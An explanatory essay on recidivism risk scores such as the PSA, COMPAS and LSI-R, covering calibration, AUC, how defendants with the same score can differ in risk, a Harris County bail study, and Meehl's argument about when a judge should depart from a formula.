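# Recidivism Scores and the Individual Case: What the Tools Miss and What Judges Should Do

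## What a recidivism score says about a defendant

A recidivism score is a number, or a band such as "low" or "high", that expresses how likely a person accused or convicted of a crime is to offend again. Courts get it from a risk assessment tool, a fixed procedure that calculates it from recorded facts about the person. In the United States, judges consult these scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial and, in many places, when sentencing. Probation officers, prison staff and parole boards use them too.

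A recidivism score is advice to the judge, who makes the decision. The usual justification is that two defendants with the same score may still differ in ways that bear on their future conduct, and a judge who has read the file and heard the lawyers may notice the difference. The strength of this justification depends partly on what goes into a score, how accurate scores are, and what the law requires of a judge who receives one.

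### How a tool turns facts into a score

Developers collect the records of people whom courts released, note who reoffended, and look for recorded facts that distinguish those people from the rest. They give each useful fact a weight. To score a new defendant, an officer looks up the same facts, adds the weights and converts the total into a risk band.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for pretrial decisions, is a good example because its full scoring rules are public. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures created it in 2013 from 1.5 million cases in nearly 300 jurisdictions. Only about half of those cases were usable, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool. In the others, the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. The researchers chose nine factors covering age, the current charge and the criminal record.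 *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these tools (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), reports that the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how strongly each factor shifts the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers.

The PSA produces one score for missing a court date, another for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. The table applies the new-arrest points from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) to two invented defendants, both facing non-violent charges.

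| Recorded fact | Points available | Defendant aged 21 | Defendant aged 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 0 | 2 |
| Missed court dates in past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more | 1 | 1 |
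| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 7 |

A total of 7 converts to a 5 on the tool's six-point scale. If neither defendant missed a court date more than two years ago, both also score 4 out of 6 on the scale for missing court, and neither receives the violence flag. The judge therefore gets identical results for a young man with one minor conviction and an open case, and for a middle-aged man with a prison record and three violent convictions.

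These results do not include a recommendation. Local officials add one through a grid called the Release Conditions Matrix, which pairs each combination of the two scores with a presumptive level of release, from no extra conditions to regular check-ins or electronic monitoring. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves detention out of the grid because state and federal law determine who is eligible for it. The guide also notes that a person with no criminal record who is charged with first-degree violence will score very low, so many jurisdictions advise judges to consider stricter conditions for such charges whatever the score. Drawing the lines between risk bands is also a policy choice, because statistics cannot determine whether a 20% or a 45% chance of reoffending should count as "high risk".

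COMPAS, a commercial product of Northpointe (now Equivant), is harder to inspect because the company publishes little about the formula. Researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. COMPAS gives each person a decile from 1 to 10, which ranks them against a comparison population. Each agency chose that population when it set up the software: people in jail, people in prison, people under supervision in the community, or a composite (Northpointe, 2012). A decile of 8 therefore does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) examined 16,303 probation cases and found that each decile held about a tenth of them, as intended, and that the rearrest rate rose with each decile.

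The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), the best-known of the Level of Service tools, dates from the 1990s and is among the most widely used tools in the world for sentencing and probation. Its designers chose the form of the calculation in advance, based on psychological and criminological research, rather than searching the data for the best-fitting formula as a modern machine-learning system would.

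Most tools in use are simple statistical formulas of these kinds, despite frequent talk of "AI" in the courtroom. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working system built on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026) criticizes the tendency to discuss and govern very different criminal justice technologies as though they were one thing.

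### Calibration and AUC

A score describes how often similar people reoffended. In the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA, about 90% of people with the lowest score on both scales came back to court and stayed free of arrest. A new defendant with that score belongs to the same reference class, the group whose past rate is used to estimate his own risk. One issue in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, was whether a court may treat such a group rate as evidence about one person. A more practical difficulty is that the rate may differ from place to place. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research tells courts new to the PSA that they will not know their own success rate for any score until they have used the tool and analysed the results.

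One measure of a tool's performance is calibration, or how closely predicted rates of reoffending match observed rates. Suppose a tool assigns a 40% risk to 200 people. If 80 of them reoffend, the tool is well calibrated at that level. If only 42 do, the predicted number is 1.9 times the observed number, so the stated risk is almost double the real one. A tool can be well calibrated without being useful. If 30% of all defendants reoffend, a tool that assigns a 30% risk to every defendant is perfectly calibrated but does not show which defendants are more likely to reoffend.

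The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose that two of five released defendants reoffended, with scores of 5 and 3, and the other three did not, with scores of 4, 2 and 1. There are six ways to pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender, and the reoffender has the higher score in every pair except 3 and 4. The AUC is therefore five-sixths, or about 0.83. (Ties count as half.) Researchers prefer this measure to the percentage of correct predictions, which can mislead when reoffending is rare. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, predicting that nobody will is right more than 95% of the time.

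The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged, even though a well-calibrated tool would then predict half the actual rate of reoffending. From an AUC of 0.70, a judge can infer that the tool ranks a person who reoffends above one who doesn't about 70% of the time, but not how many people in the "high" band go on to reoffend.

Published AUCs for risk assessment tools are modest. In *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) gave most weight to 16 studies with more than 500 participants and no tool developer among the authors. The AUCs in those studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, and those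 for the LSI-R from 0.58 to 0.69. Smaller studies and studies by developers tended to report higher values.

The two reviews report fairly similar numbers but describe them very differently. Desmarais and colleagues call the validity of pretrial tools typically "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call the performance of sentencing tools "poor to moderate". Fazel and colleagues also note that researchers apply inconsistent benchmarks to the AUC, which is a reason to trust the figures over the adjectives. Either way, the tools do better than chance but leave a great deal unpredicted.

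There is much less evidence on calibration, although a judge can take a stated percentage at face value only if the tool is well calibrated. Only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues found reported calibration, both for the Static-99, a tool for sexual reoffending. The ratio of expected to observed reoffenders was 1.90 in one study and 1.30 in the other, where the margin of error included perfect calibration. Fazel and colleagues also rated 14 of the 16 larger independent studies at high risk of bias, though they acknowledge that the checklist they used comes from medicine and may be too strict for research on crime.

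### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

All these figures depend on how researchers count reoffending. Nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes, so studies count what the authorities record. Some studies in the sentencing review counted any new arrest, while others counted a new charge, a conviction or a return to prison, over periods from six months to ten years or more. The same tool can look better or worse depending on that choice. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* defines the PSA's "new criminal arrest" broadly, to include an arrest by citation or summons as well as one that ends in custody.

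Arrest records omit the many crimes that police never learn about, and they include some arrests of people who did nothing wrong. Police also make more arrests for the same amount of offending where they patrol more heavily, so a person's chance of rearrest depends partly on where he lives. Critics of pretrial tools therefore argue that the data reflect policing that targets people of color. A tool can be perfectly calibrated for rearrest and still overstate the chance of crime in one neighbourhood and understate it in another. Most American studies also missed arrests in other states because they could search only one state's records.

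Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that studies deserve more confidence when they measure outcomes that depend less on policing, such as missed court dates. The same caution applies to claims in judges' favor. If a judge releases a high-scoring defendant and sees no new arrest, the judge may have assessed him correctly, or he may have reoffended without being caught.

### What the law lets each decision-maker weigh

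Bail is the narrowest decision. The defendant has not been convicted, so punishment is not a lawful aim. *Public safety assessment*, a study of the tool, lists two grounds for release decisions: public safety and the likelihood of a return to court. Some states recognize only the second. Judges may also consider employment, community ties and marital status. The legal question is largely a prediction, so a risk score addresses most of it.

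Sentencing is broader, because the judge must consider what the offence deserves and what might deter others as well as the risk that this offender poses. The principle of individualized sentencing also requires a sentence that fits the particular offender and offence. Even a perfect forecast would settle only part of that. Scores can reach the judge through a presentence report, and they may inform the choice of treatment as well as the length of the sentence. Michigan's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) describes "evidence based sentencing" as using research to assess an offender's risk and needs and to recommend programmes that reduce reoffending. Virginia went further and tied the score to a recommendation for an alternative to prison.

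Probation is a sentence served in the community under conditions the court sets. Probation officers often use a score to decide how closely to supervise the offender. If the offender breaks the conditions, the court considers both the violation itself and the risk in deciding whether to revoke probation. Parole is release from prison before the full term has run. A parole board typically considers the danger to the public, conduct in prison and, in many states, the seriousness of the original crime. The rules for both probation and parole vary by state.

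These differences complicate any comparison between judges and tools. If a judge denies bail to a low-scoring defendant, she has probably predicted something different from the tool. If she sends a low-scoring offender to prison, she may agree with the tool's prediction but think the crime deserves prison.

### The argument for giving judges the last word

The case for judicial discretion, so far as it rests on prediction, has three premises and a conclusion:

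1. People with the same score differ in their chance of reoffending.
2. Judges can detect the difference.
3. Decisions improve when judges act on what they detect.
4. Therefore judges should have the last word.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a notation that shows what each premise requires. Let *Y* be the outcome and *X* the recorded facts. The tool's prediction is *f(X)* and the judge's is *g(X, U, ε)*, where *U* is unrecorded information, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse, and *ε* is noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's fatigue. Differences within a score exist if, among people with the same *f(X)*, *Y* still varies with *U* or with details of *X* that the formula treats alike. Detection requires the judge's prediction to change with those differences in the right direction. Improvement requires more, because a judge who takes in *U* also takes in *ε*,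 and the gain from *U* must exceed the loss from *ε*.

So the existence of differences does not show that judges can see them. Seeing some of them may not lead to better decisions either, because a judge might correctly spot one defendant who is safer than his score suggests and, with equal confidence, misjudge three others. But even if judges could not see the differences or use them to make better decisions, they would still have one claim to the final say at sentencing, because someone has to weigh punishment against risk and a forecast cannot do that.

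The argument affects many cases. Close to two-thirds of American jurisdictions used a pretrial tool, according to a 2019 survey cited in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023). FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that the Justice Department's 2025 inventory of its AI systems classes PATTERN, which estimates federal prisoners' risk of recidivism, as "high-impact". Michigan plans to extend statistical scoring to life inside prison. From 1 December 2026, selected men's prisons will pilot a tool that predicts violence by prisoners and helps sort them into four security levels, according to Mathews (2026) in *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*.

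## How two defendants with the same score can differ in risk

The two invented defendants, aged 21 and 45, have the same PSA scores but very different records. The argument for judicial discretion starts from the premise that such people can differ in their chance of reoffending, which is its easiest premise to defend. It is much harder to establish how large the differences are, and some of them depend on things nobody can know when the judge decides.

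### Three rates behind one score

A defendant's "risk" can mean any of three rates. As before, *X* stands for the recorded facts, *U* for unrecorded information and *Y* for the outcome, here 1 for reoffending and 0 for not. Let *S* be the score. With a vertical bar for "given", the rates are:

- P(*Y* = 1 | *S*), the share who reoffend among people with the same score
- P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the share among people with the same recorded facts
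- P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *U*), the share among people with the same recorded facts and the same unrecorded ones

Calibration depends only on the rate among people with the same score, so a tool can be well calibrated whatever the other two rates are. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call the rate among people with the same recorded facts "true risk". They treat a score as an approximation of that rate, sometimes a loose one.

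Two defendants with the same score can differ widely in risk. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a cancer test that assigns a probability of 60% to a group of patients, 60% of whom do have cancer. The test is calibrated, but it could be that everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do. They call the resulting error "grouping loss", because it comes from grouping different people under one number.

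A tool can be calibrated even if it uses very little information. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores loan applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. Its scores could match the default rate in every neighbourhood and still lead it to refuse reliable borrowers who live in risky ones.

The PSA groups people twice. First, different records can reach the same total. Under the points table that Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research publishes, 34 combinations of answers add up to 7 on the new-arrest scale, excluding impossible records such as a prison sentence without a conviction. Then, different totals can become the same score. Totals of 7 and 8 both become a 5, which 65 combinations can produce, and every total from 9 to 13 becomes a 6. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that merging scores into bands this way can add to the hidden differences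 in risk but never reduce them.

Even if a tool gave the exact rate for people with the same recorded facts (*X*), those people could still differ in *U*. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) calls such cases "algorithmically indistinguishable", meaning that the predictive algorithm cannot tell them apart. A better formula can bring the score closer to the rate for people with the same *X*, but separating two people whose *X* is identical takes new information.

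Researchers can observe whether a person reoffends, but not that person's probability of reoffending. They can, however, split people with the same score into groups and compare how often each group reoffends. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that the spread between the groups sets a minimum for the grouping loss, a measure of how much risk varies among people with the same score. It is only a minimum because risk may also vary within each group.

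A woman can be less likely to reoffend than a man with the same score. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), a study of fairness in risk scores, found that women reoffended less often than men both among defendants with COMPAS scores of 5 or more and among those with lower scores. The study counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, so these predictions were wrong more often for women, while predictions that a defendant would not reoffend were wrong more often for men. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women are also typically less likely to commit violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so a tool that ignores sex can overstate a woman's risk. For this reason, Wisconsin and some other jurisdictions have adopted separate tools for women and men.

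Separate tools for men and women do not remove the problem, because a woman also belongs to an age group, a neighbourhood and many other groups, and her score may overstate the risk of one group and understate that of another. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) uses this point to reject the common interpretation that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone who receives it.

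### A worked example with 100 people

Suppose 100 people have the same score, which corresponds to a 40% risk of reoffending, and 40 of them reoffend. Twenty of the 100 have a feature the tool does not use, such as a steady job.

| | People | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 20 | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Without the feature | 80 | 38 | 42 | 47.5% |
| Everyone with this score | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |

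The score is perfectly calibrated, although it overstates the risk of 20 people by a factor of four and slightly understates the risk of the other 80.

The AUC is one way to measure how much a judge would gain by knowing the feature. The score alone gives an AUC of 0.5, since everyone has the same one. Suppose the judge instead ranks the people without the feature as riskier. There are 40 × 60 = 2,400 ways to pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender. The ranking is right in the 38 × 18 = 684 pairs where the reoffender lacks the feature and the non-reoffender has it, and wrong in the 2 × 42 = 84 pairs where the reverse is true. The remaining 1,632 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUC is therefore (684 + 816) / 2,400 = 0.625, or about 0.63. That is within the range that Fazel and colleagues found for whole sentencing tools, although it comes from a single fact about people to whom the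 tool gave the same score.

Another answer uses variance, which measures how far outcomes lie from the forecast. If the judge assumes a 40% risk for everyone, the average squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If she instead assumes 10% for people with the feature and 47.5% for the rest, the error falls to 0.2175. Knowing the feature therefore removes 0.0225, or about 9% of the error. In Perez-Lebel and colleagues' terms, the calibration error is zero, the grouping loss is 0.0225, and the remaining 0.2175 is error that even someone who knows the feature can't remove.

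Both answers are correct. The feature is very informative about the 20 people who have it, and a judge could release them expecting only two to reoffend. It is much less informative about the other 80, whose estimated risk rises from 40% to 47.5%, which is still close to even odds. The remaining 91% of the variance comes from other causes or from chance, and the table cannot show how much comes from each. If there are other causes, some further fact might explain part of that 91%. So a judge may be right that two defendants with the same score differ in risk and still be unable to say which of them will reoffend.

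### Where the differences come from

Two defendants with the same score can differ in risk for four reasons: different profiles can add up to the same total, the record can contain errors, the tool can leave out relevant facts, and events after the decision can change what people do. A judge's chance of correcting the score varies greatly among the four.

Hamilton's lesson for people who use these tools, *Same Score, Different Person*, describes two people with the same total. One has a longer criminal history, and the other has more recent problems, such as drug use or unemployment. Their risks are equal only if the points are weighted correctly. The LS/CMI, a relative of the LSI-R, simply adds up 43 items in eight subscales, including criminal history, companions, and alcohol and drug problems. *Agency, Criminogenic Risk and Needs, and Recidivism* (Lussier, Kouassi and Frechette, 2025)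 followed 14,000 men in Quebec whom corrections staff had scored on the LS/CMI. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, went with a 47% higher risk of reoffending on one subscale and 24% on another. This suggests that people with equal totals can have unequal risks. It does not prove it, because a standard deviation is 2.4 points on the criminal history subscale but only 0.7 on the leisure subscale, so the percentages don't show the risk per point.

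Defendants with different profiles can have a similar risk of reoffending. *Using Strength and Risk Factors to Inform Treatment Typologies Over Time*, a study of men under supervision in the community, grouped them by their problems and strengths. Two groups with complex problems, one aggressive and the other not, had average scores of 40.3 and 38.2 on a measure of fixed risk factors, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hamilton's main practical point is that such men may need different treatment, even if their chances of reoffending are similar.

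A judge can usually see the factors behind a defendant's score. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to include the result for each of the nine factors in every report, next to the scores. But to correct the total, the judge would need better weights than the formula's. Developers with thousands of cases are better placed to find those weights than a judge who rarely learns what happened to the people she released.

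Errors in the record are easier for a judge to correct. Suppose the 21-year-old's pending charge had been dismissed before his arrest. Removing it cuts his point total from 7 to 4, which lowers his score from 5 to 3. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) point to typing mistakes, missing data and failures in combining databases. They also cite documented cases in which people received wrong COMPAS scores because their criminal histories were wrong, and had no way to correct the decision afterwards. Errors can also make someone look safer than he is. Rudin and colleagues mention a scoring mistake with another tool that led to the release of a man who committed a murder while on bail.

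Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research forbids officers to calculate PSA scores by hand, which prevents arithmetic mistakes but not mistakes in the records. Calibration does not reveal these mistakes, because developers fit tools to records with similar flaws. In *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), Bao, Zhou and colleagues found that pretrial datasets can contain many measurement biases and errors. The observed rate for a score of 5 may therefore include some people who should have had a 3. But a judge needs no special insight into human conduct to correct a mistake in a defendant's record. At a hearing, the defendant or his lawyer can point it out, the court can check it, and an officer can run the score again.

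People who claim that judges know more than a tool usually point to the facts it leaves out. According to California Courts' *The Public Safety Assessment*, the facts the PSA does not use include race, gender, religion, employment, income, education, drug use, family status and home address. A judge can learn many of these, but relying on some of them, especially race, is constitutionally suspect even if it would improve the forecast. Other facts, such as a relative's offer of housing, come up only at the hearing. A few are "broken-leg" facts, which are rare and checkable and make the prediction plainly wrong for one person.

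Most omitted facts are less decisive, and some add nothing to the score because the recorded facts already reflect them. The staff in Quebec also noted whether each man seemed motivated to change and whether he denied or minimized his offence. These judgments are close to the impressions of remorse and sincerity that a judge might form in court. About two-thirds of the men seemed motivated, and almost half did not deny or minimize what they had done. Lussier and colleagues found that neither judgment significantly predicted reoffending once they had taken the eight subscales into account, though they suggest that motivation may change how much the other factors matter. To correct a score for an omitted fact, a judge therefore has to know how much that fact changes the risk of someone with the defendant's record.

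Nobody can correct a score for events that have not happened yet. A man may lose his job a month after his release, or move away from the friends he used to offend with. Lussier and colleagues describe a theory of how people stop offending that emphasizes the randomness of such events and the steadying effect of marriage and work. They followed the men in their study for about five years on average, a long time for a forecast made at the start, and 42% reoffended. A judge can influence some later events by ordering treatment or supervision, but this changes the defendant's risk rather than helping the judge predict it.

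### What magistrates in Harris County relied on

Researchers can partly determine from court records whether judges use facts from outside the data. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Since a court settlement in 2019, the county has promptly released most people arrested for misdemeanors. The minority who go before a magistrate include people accused of domestic violence, repeat drunk driving or a new offence while on pretrial release. The magistrate hears from the prosecution and a public defender, then either grants a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, or sets a secured bond, which does.

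The study covers 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025 and 21 magistrates, who refused a personal bond 82.5% of the time. The researchers fitted simple decision trees to each magistrate's decisions. These trees use a short series of yes-or-no questions about the recorded facts to predict a decision. Because many different trees can fit the same decisions almost equally well, the researchers collected every tree that came within 1% of the best one on their measure of fit. They classed a decision as "unexplainable" only if none of those trees predicted it correctly.

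About 18% of decisions fell into this class, ranging from 2% to 33% across magistrates. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of them and traced every one to a gap or a mistake in the data. Some were form errors, such as ticked boxes for two incompatible kinds of bond. Others depended on records from elsewhere. For example, one defendant had missed court because he was in custody in another place, which the magistrate knew but the county's data did not show. The rest involved details of the case. For example, two men faced the same class of charge for assaulting a family member. The one who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle received a personal bond, while the one who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child did not.

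These cases support the claim that magistrates respond to unrecorded information, but 18% does not measure how often they do so. The figure is too high because it includes wrongly completed forms, which show nothing about what the magistrate knew, and the study does not break down the 100 cases by cause. It may also be too low because it leaves out any case where the magistrate relied on a brutal detail but would have made the same decision from the defendant's record alone. A tree would have predicted that decision correctly.

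Manchanda and colleagues treat the unexplained cases as noise and remove them before modelling the magistrates again. In the remaining cases, a small decision tree matched at least 85% of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. This figure overstates how well the trees fit, because the researchers had already removed the cases that no good tree could fit. Still, the trees did about equally well on grants and refusals, so they were not predicting a refusal every time. A few recorded facts, chiefly age, the number of previous warrants and certain types of charge, account for much of what these magistrates decided.

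Different magistrates appeared to follow different rules. The researchers compared the decision in a case with the decisions in two similar cases, one before the same magistrate and one before a colleague. On average, magistrates treated similar cases alike 76% of the time and agreed with one another about 55% of the time. Most magistrates matched their own decisions between 60% and 80% of the time and one another's between 50% and 60%.

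Manchanda and colleagues describe 55% agreement as close to random guessing, but 50% is the right benchmark only if the two outcomes are equally common. Two magistrates who ignored the facts and each refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases would agree about 71% of the time. The lower rate of 55% suggests that some magistrates refuse far more often than others, or that the matched cases had a more even mix of outcomes than the full set.

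Unrecorded differences between cases do not easily explain why a magistrate agrees with her own earlier decisions so much more than with her colleagues' decisions. Cases count as similar here if their recorded facts are similar, so two assaults with the same charge may have been very different. But such differences should also make a magistrate depart from her own earlier decisions. Part of the gap may come from the mix of cases. A model predicted the magistrate correctly from the facts of a case 12.7% of the time, against 4.8% for chance, which shows that magistrates did not receive quite the same cases. Part of the gap, though, comes from different views of the same recorded fact. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the models of two magistrates gave opposite answers in 94% of cases.

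### Using a fact is not the same as predicting with it

The trees in the Harris County study predict magistrates' decisions, and the study did not examine whether the defendants reoffended. It therefore shows that magistrates use unrecorded information, but not that this information helps them predict reoffending. Some of their reasons were unrelated to the defendant's risk. For example, certain magistrates tended to grant personal bonds to people whom immigration authorities wanted to hold, apparently because they expected those authorities to deal with the defendant.

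Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, explain why an expert who predicts less accurately than an algorithm can still have information to add. Suppose an outcome depends on *X*, *U* and chance, and an algorithm makes good use of *X* but lacks *U*. One expert responds crudely to both *X* and *U*, another responds crudely to *X* alone, and both add some noise. The algorithm may predict better than either expert, but only the expert who responds to *U* has something to add to it. Comparing each expert's accuracy with the algorithm's won't show which expert that is. The noise can be quite arbitrary. Eren and Mocan, cited by Alur and colleagues, found that judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.

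Alur and colleagues propose a test that does distinguish between the two experts. It pairs cases with the same or nearly the same recorded facts, swaps the expert's decisions within each pair at random, and repeats the swapping many times. If the decisions contain no information beyond *X*, the swapped versions should fit the outcomes about as well as the real decisions do. If the real decisions fit better than nearly all the swapped versions, the expert is probably using some *U* that predicts the outcome.

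Emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with internal bleeding passed the test, although a standard risk score built on nine inputs was arguably more accurate than they were. A person can therefore forecast less accurately than a score overall and still know something that it leaves out.

Applying the same test to bail would require knowing the outcome for each defendant, but courts observe reoffending only among the people they release. Manchanda and colleagues leave the accuracy of the magistrates' predictions to future work. Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that judges may act on extra information without predicting better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

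## Rare facts that should outweigh a score

Even a judge who predicts less accurately than an algorithm can be right to reject its prediction in a particular case. The standard example comes from *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In Grove and Meehl's retelling (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996), a sociologist's equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so it would be absurd to keep expecting him at the cinema.

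Meehl's book reviewed about 20 studies in which people and formulas had predicted the same outcomes, and the formula did at least as well in every one. He and Grove accept the broken leg as a real exception, but they deny that most exceptions people claim resemble it.

### What makes an exception sound

According to Grove and Meehl, the hip cast is a special case because it involves two near-certainties. Anyone who looks at the professor can see the cast, and everyone agrees on what it prevents him from doing, whatever their training or theories. The equation also made no allowance for the cast, because researchers leave out facts that are too rare to be worth including. A sound exception to a recidivism score therefore meets three conditions:

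- The fact is rare, so the formula could not have learned its effect from past cases.
- Its effect on the outcome is large and well understood.
- Someone can check that it is true.

Rarity matters because developers can weigh a common fact better than a judge can, even if their tool currently omits it. If a fact has applied to only a handful of defendants, developers have too little data to weigh it. The judge then has to rely on general knowledge, which is safe only when the fact's effect on reoffending is obvious.

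Grove and Meehl think such facts are important even though they are rare, because a wrong prediction still matters to the person concerned. There may also be many different rare facts that together affect a sizable group.

### Why people find too many exceptions

Grove and Meehl base their warning on 136 studies that compared human predictions with those of a formula, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violation. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the human was in 8, and they were about equal in the other 64. A gap as small as 60% correct against 50% counted as clear. In most of the studies the human had all the formula's information and more, so people had plenty of opportunity to notice a rare fact that the formula missed.

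What may be the earliest comparison of psychiatrists' predictions with a simple count of factors appeared in a 1928 parole study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each of 3,000 Illinois offenders, he counted how many of 21 factors were favorable or unfavorable. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted how the men would do. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided, which may have made their results look better if those cases were the hardest.

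Grove and Meehl conclude from the 136 studies that people tend to be wrong when they depart from a formula's prediction. Suppose a person and a formula both predict a yes-or-no outcome. They are equally accurate where they agree, so any difference in overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If the person were right in most of those cases, the person would be more accurate overall, which rarely happened in the studies.

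Suppose the human and the formula disagree in 30 cases out of 100, and the human gets 50 right overall while the formula gets 60. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the human was right in 10 and the formula in 20. If they are equally accurate overall, each is right in half of the disagreements. "Tend to be wrong" is therefore too strong for the 64 studies with similar results, though even in those studies people gained almost nothing by departing from the formula.

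This reasoning covers every disagreement, and few of them may involve anything like a broken leg. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that people often differ from a formula only because they weigh the same facts badly or inconsistently. Those mistakes could hide a smaller number of exceptions that people got right. If so, telling people to stop making exceptions could make their predictions worse, because they would still weigh the facts badly but no longer make the good exceptions. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this. Their advice, if research bears it out, is to trust the formula in general and set a high threshold for departing from it.

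Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl had given a similar warning in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 article in *Science*. They argued that people who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. Grove and Meehl attribute the habit partly to selective attention. People notice cases where an exception would have prevented a mistake by the formula and overlook cases where it would have caused one.

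### How false alarms outnumber true exceptions

When exceptions are rare, even a judge who is good at recognizing them will flag many people wrongly. Suppose 10,000 defendants have a score that implies a 60% risk of reoffending. For 200 of them, or one in fifty, a fact about them lowers the risk to 10%. The judge spots 80% of these true exceptions and wrongly sees an exception in 5% of the other defendants. The table also shows the results if she makes that mistake in only 0.5% of them.

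| | People | Reoffend | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the fact | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Without the fact | 9,800 | 5,980 | 61% |
| True exceptions the judge spots | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| False alarms at 5% | 490 | 299 | 61% |
| Everyone flagged, with false alarms at 5% | 650 | 315 | 48% |
| False alarms at 0.5% | 49 | 30 | 61% |
| Everyone flagged, with false alarms at 0.5% | 209 | 46 | 22% |

If she wrongly flags 5% of the people who aren't exceptions, only about a quarter of the people she flags are true exceptions. She believes they have a 10% risk of reoffending, but about 48% of them reoffend. If she wrongly flags only 0.5%, about three-quarters are true exceptions and about 22% reoffend. Finding more of the true exceptions would help much less. If she found all 200 but still wrongly flagged 5% of the others, 46% of the people she flagged would reoffend.

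Her exceptions may still be slightly better than none. Suppose the court treats everyone with this score as a future reoffender, which is a mistake in 4,000 cases. If the judge predicts that the 650 people she flags will not reoffend, she is right about 335 of them and wrong about 315, so she makes 20 fewer mistakes than the score alone. With false alarms at 0.5%, she makes 117 fewer. If her false-alarm rate rises above about 6%, she does worse than the score. (This counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which a court may not accept.)

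These figures assume that people she flags wrongly are as likely to reoffend as anyone else without the fact. Her mistakes may instead follow a pattern. If she tends to wrongly flag people with steady jobs, and they reoffend at a rate of 45%, the rate for everyone she flags falls from 48% to about 36%. If she tends to believe practised liars, and 70% of them reoffend, it rises to about 55%. She can keep false alarms low by insisting on facts that someone can check, such as a diagnosis in a medical record.

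### Seven possible exceptions

Defence lawyers and prosecutors raise many facts that a score leaves out. The table applies the three conditions to seven of them.

| Fact | Rare? | Large, well-understood effect? | Checkable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysis | Yes | Yes, for crimes that require movement | Yes | Passes for those crimes |
| Terminal illness | Yes | Yes, if he is disabled or close to death | Mostly | Passes in its late stages |
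| New job | No | No | Yes | Fails; ordinary predictor |
| Recent sobriety | No | No | Partly | Fails; ordinary predictor |
| Supportive family | No | No | Partly | Fails; ordinary predictor |
| Remorse in court | No | No | No | Fails |
| Specific threat | Fairly | Uncertain | Often | Passes in part |

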